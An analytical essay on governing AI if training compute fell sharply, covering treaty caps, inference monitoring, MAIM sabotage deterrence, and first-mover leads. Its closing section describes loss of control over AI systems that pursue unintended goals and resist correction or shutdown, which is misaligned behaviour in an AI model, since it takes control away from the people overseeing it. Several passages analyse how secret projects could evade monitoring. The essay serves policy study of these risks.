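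Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every larger cluster, move it into a declared site, and register the location, type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Members would update the register every 90 days and ask permission two weeks before moving any chips. But under the drafters' timetable, inspectors would register clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents by day 100 and smaller ones only in the second year. If training took a thousandth of the compute, those smaller clusters would be large enough to train the dangerous system.

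A technical body would run all this and answer to the council of the United States and China. Its director could lower the run limits or the cluster limit immediately if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. The body would also test models trained within the limits to see whether the same number of FLOP produced more capable models than before.

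### Other proposals

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the institute where the treaty's drafters work, suggest a stricter cluster limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Nvidia's H200, a leading chip of that year, performs as many operations a second as the H100, so their limit is about half the treaty's. The drafters mention that the technical body might later lower the treaty's limit to eight.

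Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, would set much looser limits. In *How to not build AGI*, part of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the working figure of 10^26 for transformative AI. He intends the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, and would use legal liability and safety rules for systems below it. He would also limit each AI system's inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

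Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" that combines limits built into chips, a global chip registry and production quotas. They expect any fixed threshold to go out of date, so an expert panel would revise it regularly. When a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than any earlier model had, the panel would lower the threshold.

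That method suits gradual progress. If the compute needed for training suddenly fell a thousandfold, the evidence for lowering the threshold would be a finished model that already had the dangerous abilities, and the panel might never see it if the owner kept it private.

### How long the treaty's limits would hold

If transformative AI takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, the treaty's ban at 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin for improvement. This table shows how long a small unmonitored cluster would need to train such a system as the margin disappears:

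| Saving | Run needed | 16 H100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 495 years | 990 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 99 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 1 year |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10^20 FLOP | 4 hours | 9 hours |

The treaty could work unchanged after a tenfold drop in the compute needed for training. It could also withstand a discovery on the scale of the Transformer, which, by one estimate Scher and colleagues cite, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. After a thousandfold drop, an honest developer would still have to apply for approval, which inspectors would refuse, but a dishonest one could finish training in secret within six months. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips would roughly double that time, giving investigators another six months to find the project.

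Letting models compute for longer on each answer could use up the margin even without a breakthrough. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that spends much more computation on each answer.

### Moving the caps

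To keep the same protection after a breakthrough, regulators would have to lower every limit by the same factor as the breakthrough lowers the compute needed for training. The last column assumes that governments first froze the world's stock of AI compute at its mid-2026 level of about 31 million H100-equivalents.

| Saving | Ban runs above | Require approval above | Largest unmonitored cluster | World stock, in H100-equivalents |
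|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 31 million |
| 10-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 1.6 H100s, or 19 RTX 4090 gaming cards | 3.1 million |
| 1,000-fold | 10^21 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | A fifth of an RTX 4090 | 31,000 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10^18 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | A five-thousandth of an RTX 4090 | 31 |

Regulators could drop the safety margin and require only that no unmonitored cluster be able to finish the run in under a year. The limit on unmonitored clusters would then be about 7,900 H100s today, 790 if the run needed a tenth of the compute, eight if it needed a thousandth, and a tenth of an RTX 4090 if it needed a millionth.

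Under the treaty's limit of 16 chips, a university department with three eight-chip servers would already have to hand them over to a monitored site and use them remotely. If training needed a tenth as much compute, the strict version of the rule would cover any laboratory or start-up with two H100s, while the looser version would mainly affect large companies, national laboratories and a few universities. The looser version would reach ordinary departments and small firms once the compute needed had fallen by a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

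The strict rule starts to cover home computers when the saving reaches about 190-fold, because a single RTX 4090 then exceeds the limit. Under the looser rule, this happens at about 95,000-fold. Ordinary progress would produce a 190-fold saving in just under five years at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well as chips.

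### What each step would cost

Before any breakthrough, the treaty would stop developers from training larger models, though they could keep selling access to the ones they have. Scher and colleagues accept that it would also end the United States' lead in AI, hurt financial markets and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

If training a given model took a tenth of the compute, a strict response would be to ban runs above 10^23 FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Below that limit, anyone training a model on one H100 for more than a month would need approval. Start-ups and universities could still do a lot of useful work, but they would have to wait for inspectors.

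If training took a thousand times less compute and the treaty's limits were lowered to match, the ban would cover general-purpose models roughly the size of GPT-2. Developers would need approval for any run longer than seven hours on one H100, which would have included the original Transformer experiments. The treaty lets its technical body exempt safe activities such as medical and self-driving technology, so some narrow systems could continue. But most academic machine learning research would depend on permission from Washington and Beijing.

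If training took a million times less compute, a cap lowered to match would make it illegal to train a model on a gaming card for more than about eight hours. Enforcing that would mean supervising what people did on their home computers.

Cutting the world's stock of AI chips would be even more expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, replacing 31 million H100-equivalents would cost nearly $1 trillion. This estimate is probably too high, because newer chips give more performance per dollar. Even so, a strict response to a tenfold saving would mean scrapping hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and many of today's AI services would close.

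Waiting for chips to wear out would be cheaper but far too slow. If factories stopped making them and 9% failed each year, the stock would take 24 years to shrink to a tenth of its size and 73 years to shrink to a thousandth. A limit of 31,000 H100-equivalents would also have to cover gaming cards. If the average graphics chip were a hundredth as fast as an H100, then 100 million of them, about a year's production before the AI boom, would equal a million H100s.

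### Why keep a cap that small projects can evade?

Owners of many chips would gain more from a breakthrough than owners of few, and a cap could still hold them back. With a method a thousand times more efficient, a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 10^27 does today. Without the limit, OpenAI's end-2025 chips could do 5,000 times that much computation in 90 days. Under the scaling law that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses, the part of prediction error that training can remove would be about a quarter as large in the uncapped model as in the capped one. The cap would still let small groups train a system that needed 10^26 FLOP before the breakthrough, but it could prevent a far stronger one. Governments therefore shouldn't abandon a cap on run size just because some people can get round it.

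Total compute also limits how many copies of a system can run. The next table uses peak speeds and three estimates of what a human-level copy needs: a few dozen chips, in line with Sastry and colleagues; Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain; and the much lower figure that Byrnes implies.

| Needed for one copy | Copies that all the world's AI chips could run | Copies in one system at Aguirre's limit |
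|---|---|---|
| 30 H100s | 1 million | 3,300 |
| One H100 | 31 million | 100,000 |
| A fiftieth of an H100 | 1.5 billion | 5 million |

A limit on inference would be most effective if each copy needed many chips. But on Byrnes's figure, one system could legally include as many workers as a small country has. Running a copy ten times faster takes roughly ten times the compute, so an owner at the limit would have to choose between more workers and faster ones.

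Experiments need compute too. An owner with 1.7 million chips could run more than 50,000 experiments at once, each using 32 chips, while an owner with 1,000 chips could run 31. If AI systems were doing the research, that difference might determine who improved the method fastest.

A freeze on chip production would become more useful after a breakthrough, even though it would no longer prevent dangerous training runs. It would limit the number of AI copies to what existing chips could run, apart from gains in efficiency. Without a freeze, the world's stock would be 46 times larger in four years at its recent growth rate. A freeze would also be fairly easy to check. Scher and colleagues note that probably only two or three plants can make the kind of processor used in most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory.

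Limits on inference are useful against dangers that come from running many copies of an AI, such as a company or army replacing its staff with millions of AI workers. They are much weaker when a single copy could do the damage, for example by explaining how to make a biological weapon.

### What inference providers could check

No major compute threshold limits inference. Ansari examined 20 methods to monitor, verify or restrict it, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. Fifteen build on products that large providers already sell. He also considered how each method would perform in 12 cases, which combine three levels of attacker skill with four roles (developer, company running the model, user, and someone who retrains the model). Some cases don't apply to every method.

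| Mechanism | What it would provide | Readiness | Adequate, partial and inadequate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Compute used by each request | Deployable | 3, 1, 2 |
| Account checks and request logs | Which customer made a request | Deployable | 2, 2, 2 |
| Rate limits | A ceiling on each customer's use | Deployable | 2, 4, 0 |
| Off-switch | A way to suspend a running system | Deployable | 2, 5, 2 |
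| Secure-enclave attestation | Evidence of which model gave an answer | Near-term | 2, 6, 1 |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Proof of the same without revealing the model | Requires R&D | 0, 0, 3 |
| Power and cost per request | An independent sign of heavy use | Speculative | 0, 0, 6 |

The readiness scale is the one Ansari used for hardware controls. A "deployable" rating doesn't show that a regulator could rely on the mechanism. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with him on five and rating the other two more cautiously.

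With the deployable tools, a government could require large providers to report customers who ran unusually many copies of a model, and to cut off those who exceeded a limit. Inspectors would have to act quickly because providers may not keep records for long. OpenAI, for example, normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and it lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Checking requests would also invade users' privacy more than checking training runs does.

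Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a skilled state that runs the models itself. The ratings apply to commercial services, so they give little reason to think the mechanisms would work on open models run on private computers. If a breakthrough sharply cut the compute needed for training, more people could train and run their own models and would not need OpenAI or Google. Someone who rented bare chips to run a private model would leave a record of the rental but not of the requests made to the model.

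Inference would be harder to detect if it needed less hardware. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes that operators report any system running at more than 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s at peak. If each copy of a human-level AI needed one H100, an owner could run 1,000 copies before having to report, but if each needed a fiftieth of an H100, the owner could run 50,000. To catch a group of 1,000 of these more efficient copies, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 20 H100s, which would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

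### Would a cap come too late?

The most serious objection to introducing a cap after the discovery is that only law-abiding developers would obey it. Inspectors can find large companies' data centres, but a criminal group or a secret state project might need only 32 chips. If regulators lowered the cap to 10^21 FLOP and enforced it only on the companies, violators could train systems with 100 times the compute allowed to everyone else.

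The method would probably spread faster than governments could agree on a cap and put it into effect. Keep the Future Human notes that the EU's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed, longer than a leading company could expect to keep its discovery secret. Even if the United States and China signed the draft treaty on the day of the discovery and it took effect at once, members would have 120 days to register their chips, a month longer than a 32-chip training run takes.

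If a treaty were already in force, its director could use emergency powers to lower the limits faster, but the state that held the breakthrough would have a strong reason to veto the change after 30 days. Every laboratory in the world would also learn from a public cut from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP that a thousandfold saving was possible, which could speed up rediscovery. The director could hide the size of the saving by making a much larger or smaller cut, but a larger cut would ban harmless work and a smaller one would leave dangerous work legal.

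Supporters reply that a cap doesn't have to last forever. Aguirre concedes that caps may need to become tighter or may stop mattering as algorithms improve, but he thinks they would still give governments valuable time. The amount of time depends on whether whoever violates the cap has the cheaper training method.

Someone who already had working code could finish a 32-chip run in 90 days. Limiting them to 16 chips would delay them by about three months, and limiting them to eight by about nine. They might avoid the delay by linking several small groups of chips over the internet. If training needed a million times less compute, the delay would be only hours.

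A rival who knew only that the method existed would have to experiment to find it. Suppose this took the equivalent of ten full-sized runs. A company with 320 chips could do those in 90 days, but a secret team with 16 would need five years, and one with eight would need ten. Clever small-scale tests would shorten these times, and so would AI systems that suggested better experiments. A cap already in force when the method was discovered could therefore delay rivals by years while the method stayed secret, but only by months once someone published the code.

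## Does the threat of sabotage still deter when little compute is needed?

Unlike a compute cap, deterrence doesn't require governments to reach an agreement, because a state can warn its rivals that it will sabotage any AI project that threatens its security. That threat can help deter a project that needs a huge data centre. If a rival could train the same system on 32 chips, the threat would do little to stop the training, though it might still limit how widely the rival used the system.

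### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. Each state would expect this and so would not try to gain dominance.

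Their paper describes a ladder of responses that starts with espionage, moves to covert sabotage of a rival's training runs, then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether stronger measures are necessary.

The proposal relies on the size of today's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion and draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling, so its owner couldn't hide it or move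 it quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this vulnerability by not fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation.

### Seven conditions and three projects

David Abecassis, who later helped to draft the treaty that would halt work on superintelligence, took seven conditions for successful deterrence from military theory and tested MAIM against them in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) He had large projects in mind. This table applies his conditions to a project that needs 100,000 chips, one that needs 32 and one that needs a single chip:

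| Condition | 100,000 chips | 32 chips | One chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival can't do what you fear without crossing your red line | Yes, if the line is a large cluster | Only if the line covers every small cluster | Only if it covers ordinary computers |
| You can tell when the rival crosses it | Partly | Rarely | Almost never |
| You can state the line clearly | Yes | Yes, but this may reveal a secret method | Same |
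| You are able to carry out the threat | You can cause delay, perhaps not failure | Only if you find every site | Almost never |
| The rival believes you are willing | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| The threatened cost exceeds the rival's gain | Perhaps | Only if you punish more than the project | Same |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Usually, if it is a state | States usually do; private groups vary | Same |

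When powerful AI takes little compute to train, monitoring fails first, and states then can't stop a rival's project because they can't sabotage something they haven't found. The number of chips matters much less to whether a state can communicate its demands and a rival government can understand them.

Red lines might still work if powerful AI took little compute to train but a lot to run. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A thousand AI researchers would occupy 30,000 H100s if each copy took 30 chips, but only 20 if each took a fiftieth of a chip, as Byrnes's figures imply. Crossing the line would therefore be visible only if each copy still needed a lot of hardware.

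MIRI thinks this line comes too late. A rival might go from permitted work to a decisive advantage very quickly, or approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. That makes sense if powerful AI needs a lot of compute. If it needed a thousand times less, the necessary chips would already be in server rooms around the world, and attacking chip factories would not remove them.

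Time is the other problem with monitoring. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain that a state must detect and respond to a dangerous project within the "breakout time", the time a rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Training a system with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take only 29 days, but building the data centre would give rivals months of warning. If 32 chips were enough, a team could skip construction and finish in 90 days. If one chip were enough, training would take about three days.

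Barnett and Scher also consider a rival who only has to retrain an existing model slightly, which they say other states might find very hard to detect or prevent. They were writing about AI that takes a lot of compute to train, so this rival depends on a large model that somebody has already trained. If a new method needed little compute, training from scratch would pose the same difficulty.

A warning against a particular technique would reveal that the technique works, just as a sudden cut in a compute cap would. A state could issue a vaguer warning against "destabilising" research, but then the rival might not know what to avoid.

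MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, even a large one. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice tampering and return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack removed 11% of a project's chips, a 90-day run would take 101 days. In two sets of wargames, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but kept going. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small.

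A state might be more willing to attack a small project than a large one, because a quiet intrusion into one server room is less provocative than a missile strike on a giant data centre. But small clusters may sit in universities or in commercial buildings that many customers share. A team could also rent its chips in a neutral country, or in the country that wanted to stop it. If it rented them in the country that wanted to stop it, the government could order the cloud company to close the account and would not need deterrence.

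A state also loses less if it is caught. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state would lose its programme if it obeyed the threat and about as much if it defied it, so it has little more to lose by defying it. Their objection is stronger when sabotage would set a state back by at most $140,000 and 90 days, since many governments would accept that loss for a chance at transformative AI.

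Finally, deterrence assumes that whoever receives the threat controls the project. When training takes 100,000 chips, almost every possible developer is a state or a company that a state can identify. If training took far fewer, China could threaten Washington without restraining a start-up in Texas whose work Washington didn't know about.

### The chance of destroying every copy

If a developer trains the same system at n separate sites, and an attacker has an independent probability p of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is p^n. A state that found 90% of sites and destroyed 90% of those it found would have a p of 81%.

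| Chance of finding and destroying each site | 1 site | 3 sites | 10 sites | 30 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The developer succeeds if even one site survives. With ten sites, the attacker would need a 99% success rate at each to have a 90% chance of stopping the project.

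Copying a compute-heavy project is expensive. Ten runs on 32,000 chips each would cost $1.4 billion at the rental price used earlier, and few countries could find enough chips. Ten runs on 32 chips each would cost $1.4 million. For the price of one large run, a developer could pay for 1,000 small ones, and an attacker with a 99% chance of stopping each small run would have about one chance in 23,000 of stopping them all.

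The sites might not be independent. An informant could hand over the whole list, or one flaw in shared software could disable every copy, and the chance of stopping the project would then be much higher than p^n. In the example of a five-person team, the chance that an insider would report it during a 90-day run was about 6%. If the attacker relied only on informants, the chance of stopping that team would be at most about 6%, however good the attacker's weapons were. Extra sites might also need extra staff, any of whom could report the project.

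Spreading a project across many sites makes it easier to discover but harder to stop. If an attacker had an independent 20% chance of finding each of ten sites, the chance of finding at least one would be 89%, but the chance of finding all ten would be one in ten million. The attacker would probably learn that its rival had the project but be unable to destroy it. This is the most dangerous result, because the attacker would have a strong reason to act but could not rely on sabotage, its narrowest option.

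The same formula applies if a developer restarts in a new place after each attack. If every attempt had an 80% chance of being found and destroyed, there would be about a 67% chance that one of the first five succeeded. Five full-length attempts would take 15 months, or less if the attacker struck early.

### What sabotage leaves behind

Barnett and Scher cite Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War as a precedent. The Germans depended on heavy water from one plant in Norway. Norwegian commandos damaged the plant in February 1943, but it was producing again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany. The campaign worked because heavy water was scarce and Germany had no other large source, even though German physicists still knew what they wanted it for.

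If a method needs little compute, a team that lost its 32 chips could buy or rent others. If it had saved its progress elsewhere, it might lose only a few hours of training. The team could keep the code on a memory stick, and people who understood the method could write it again if it were lost. An attack could destroy the method only by reaching every copy of the code and everyone who knew how it worked, which would be impossible once the method was published.

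In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about gradual progress. They argue that deterrence could slow AI but probably couldn't halt it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving while states threatened each other's data centres. Eventually a developer could surpass today's frontier models without a big data centre. A sudden breakthrough would make this possible sooner.

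Physical sabotage would still have some use. A state that could train a powerful system on 32 chips would need far more chips to run millions of copies or repeat the method at full scale. Its rivals could see its largest data centres and threaten to disable them. That threat would matter much less if each copy needed only a fraction of a chip, because the state could then run tens of thousands of copies on hidden hardware.

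### From denial to punishment

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, the threat to make a rival's project fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens enough harm to outweigh the benefits of success, for example through sanctions or attacks on unrelated industries. MIRI notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate. A state couldn't credibly threaten to stop a rival's 32-chip training run, so it would have to rely more on punishment.

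*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formal way to see what punishment would add. Its model of a nuclear standoff finds how valuable victory must be before a state launches a first strike. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates, and I the cost of acting. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero, so the state is indifferent when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. The threshold is therefore:

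V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50%, the prize must be worth 102 for a strike to make sense. If π falls to 10%, the prize must be worth 910. A secure ability to retaliate lowers π and so makes a first strike unattractive.

The model's race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) includes no such retaliation. Waiting doesn't make a global catastrophe any less likely, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a state's decision to race. A credible punishment aimed only at the racing state would affect that decision, because the state could avoid it by holding back.

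But the punishing state would first have to know that somebody had broken the rule. Suppose a racing state keeps its gain even when caught, and faces punishment only if someone exposes it. The expected punishment outweighs the gain only if the punishment is larger than the gain divided by the chance of exposure. The punishment must therefore be 1.1 times the gain if the chance of exposure is 90%, and about 17 times the gain if it is 6%, as in the five-person example. A state that expected to win lasting security from transformative AI might doubt that anyone would impose a punishment that large, or survive imposing it.

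Rivals could also learn of a project too late to stop it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes this as a veto over the other side's strategy. If cheap training produced a system that strong, the threat of sabotage could work only during the training run.

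States might also attack the people who know the method, as Israel did when it killed Iranian scientists. Or they might strike earlier, on weaker evidence, before a rival could turn a suspected method into a finished system. Since they couldn't find the small clusters, they would probably aim at what they could see, such as large data centres, laboratories or chip plants. Those attacks would hurt the rival and could limit its use of the method, but they might miss the project that provoked them.

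Mistaken fear could be enough to make a state attack a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is stronger, and that even unjustified worries about a first strike can make states quick to act in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state that wrongly believes its rival is training an advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and fires missiles at the data centre.

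### Is the race to blame?

The main criticisms of MAIM predate interest in very cheap training. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable red line, missiles that everyone could see coming, and retaliation that was almost certain to succeed, and find that AI lacks most of them. They also note that China would risk a nuclear response if it sabotaged an American project, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left that option open after a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

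Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Spies already watch rival AI programmes, and military planners would prepare to disrupt them anyway. MAIM would add agreed escalation ladders, talks about red lines and some transparency, giving a state that felt threatened options short of war. It would also be useful even if it didn't stop every project, because a rival would have to spend heavily on protection to resist sabotage, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions.

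MAIM's defenders are right that a government suspecting a secret 32-chip project would have reason to panic with or without the doctrine. Talks between the two governments could still prevent some mistakes. However, the case that MAIM would calm the situation assumes that resisting sabotage is slow, costly and visible, but moving a 32-chip project to another building is quick, cheap and easy to hide. A public threat to attack AI projects would also give developers another reason to hide them.

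Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, which answers part of the comparison with nuclear weapons. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. Their answer works for denial, since a wrecked data centre is a setback whoever wrecked it, but punishment requires identifying the right state. Iran is also a poor guide to AI that needs little compute, because its nuclear programme needed large enrichment plants that an attacker could find.

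Supporters of deterrence by sabotage have a good answer to the objection that its red lines are vague. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on essential infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe the attack would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Deliberately vague threats can therefore deter attacks. However, everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a successful secret training run might go unnoticed, so the threatening state would not know to respond.

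Espionage is the part of the original proposal that would still work best, because poor security at AI laboratories would let spies read about a method however few chips it needed. Arnold's objection applies here too, since a spy who confirmed that the method worked might also have stolen it. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably accept some theft, because sharing a discovery narrows the gap between rivals, but theft would also give more people the method.

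### Inspection by AI

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated that AI might one day need "fewer computational resources". They hoped AI systems could then carry out inspections, similar to the automated review Scher proposes for laboratories.

This might catch even a 32-chip run at a declared site, because the inspecting system would examine the work rather than the size of the cluster. But a system that had never encountered the new method might classify it as ordinary research.

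Inspectors would also have trouble getting access. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a threat to punish violations is weak until inspectors can detect them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states need a strong reason to build verification at all, and that fear of sabotage could be that reason. Their argument is plausible if states have years to negotiate. But a state that had just discovered a low-compute training method would have little reason to open its laboratories, and its rival might not yet know there was anything to inspect.

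### Staying vulnerable on purpose

A defender of MAIM, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested another way to preserve deterrence as compute needs fall. States could agree to keep their chips centralised even when they no longer had to, report where the chips were and how they were being used, and avoid fortifying the buildings. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground data centre before its rival finished it.

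Such an agreement would preserve the threat of sabotage against the largest projects, which could use a new method at a scale nobody else could match. To cover small projects too, it would have to include almost every chip. If China centralised 99% of its roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% would still be enough for about 875 clusters of 32. The United States has far more chips, so it would have more left over to account for.

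Recent American proposals would instead protect AI projects from sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, with responses that could include economic sanctions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. Mazarr proposes that AI facilities be hidden, dispersed and defended, and that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects.

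Mazarr bases his proposal on the view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment will tempt a state to attack. He allows that this could change if one profound threshold left a state facing strategic defeat. A thousandfold fall in the cost of training might be such a threshold, especially if only one side had the method. A promise not to attack would then be harder to believe, and dispersing the chips would make each side's secret projects harder to find. Protecting power grids and computer networks would still help, because a state can do so without knowing where its rival's chips are.

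## What could the first state to hold the breakthrough do with its lead?

A state that had the method before its rivals could build the strongest system possible and seek lasting superiority. It could also keep quiet and build nothing, invite others into a joint project, offer them the benefits in return for restraint, or use its lead only to strengthen its defences. The best choice depends partly on how long the lead would last. A leading company might keep the method secret for six months to two years, and a small state programme might do so for up to five years, so a three-month lead would be unlucky and a three-year lead fairly good.

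| Choice | With a three-month lead | With a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Build for superiority | Time to train strong systems, but not to manufacture many weapons | Time for new weapons, factories and several generations of AI |
| Keep quiet and build nothing | Costs little and gains little | Gives safety researchers real time, but delays medical and economic benefits |
| Propose a joint project | Too short to negotiate a treaty | Long enough to negotiate, if the holder starts early |
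| Offer benefits for restraint | Partners have barely begun to use the service | Partners may depend on it |
| Strengthen defences only | Can fix software that updates itself | Can replace some vulnerable equipment |

Training would take up little of even a short lead. If the method worked on many chips at once, 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in about two hours. Testing the system and turning it into something useful would take much longer.

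### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overpower its rivals without cancelling out their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome nuclear weapons too, perhaps by locating every missile submarine or shooting down retaliatory missiles.

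AI might provide such an advantage by speeding up research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They think even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a three-year lead 30 years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for military dominance. A state might need to be many generations of AI ahead, and its rivals could catch up by stealing its models. They also cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that states can't quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, a state would still need time to make large numbers of weapons, such as drones.

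The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and still could not dominate the Soviet Union. It had just 13 bombs at the end of 1947 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), and its planners did not know where many of the important targets were. AI could be different because it might design its own successors. Still, a three-month lead looks too short to gain an advantage that depends on factories. A short lead would be most dangerous in cyberweapons, which need no factories.

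### Building as fast as possible

The best argument for speed is that someone else will eventually find the method, and a hostile dictatorship with a decisive advantage could make its rule permanent. Moving first would also bring new medicines and economic growth sooner.

Barnett and Scher say that to succeed, an American national project would have to stay ahead, keep its systems from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 90% chance of doing each of these, it would have only a 48% chance of doing all seven. The chances are not really independent, but a project can fail in many ways even if each step looks likely to succeed.

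The leading state might also be tempted to attack rivals before they caught up. In the late 1940s several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back partly because the public was tired of war, its forces were too weak, and it lacked the intelligence to choose targets. Choosing targets would be harder with AI, because a rival's 32-chip cluster would be more difficult to find than a reactor.

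### Losing control of a system built in haste

People lose control of an AI system if it pursues goals they did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Developers have no reliable way to rule this out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by Joseph Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and the developer has to stop if its systems are about to pass it.

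A breakthrough that reduces the compute needed for training could take a developer past the limit in a single run, with no intermediate systems to learn from. Racing makes this worse because, if it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if AI systems took over AI research at full speed, people would probably lose control, because nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they think officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

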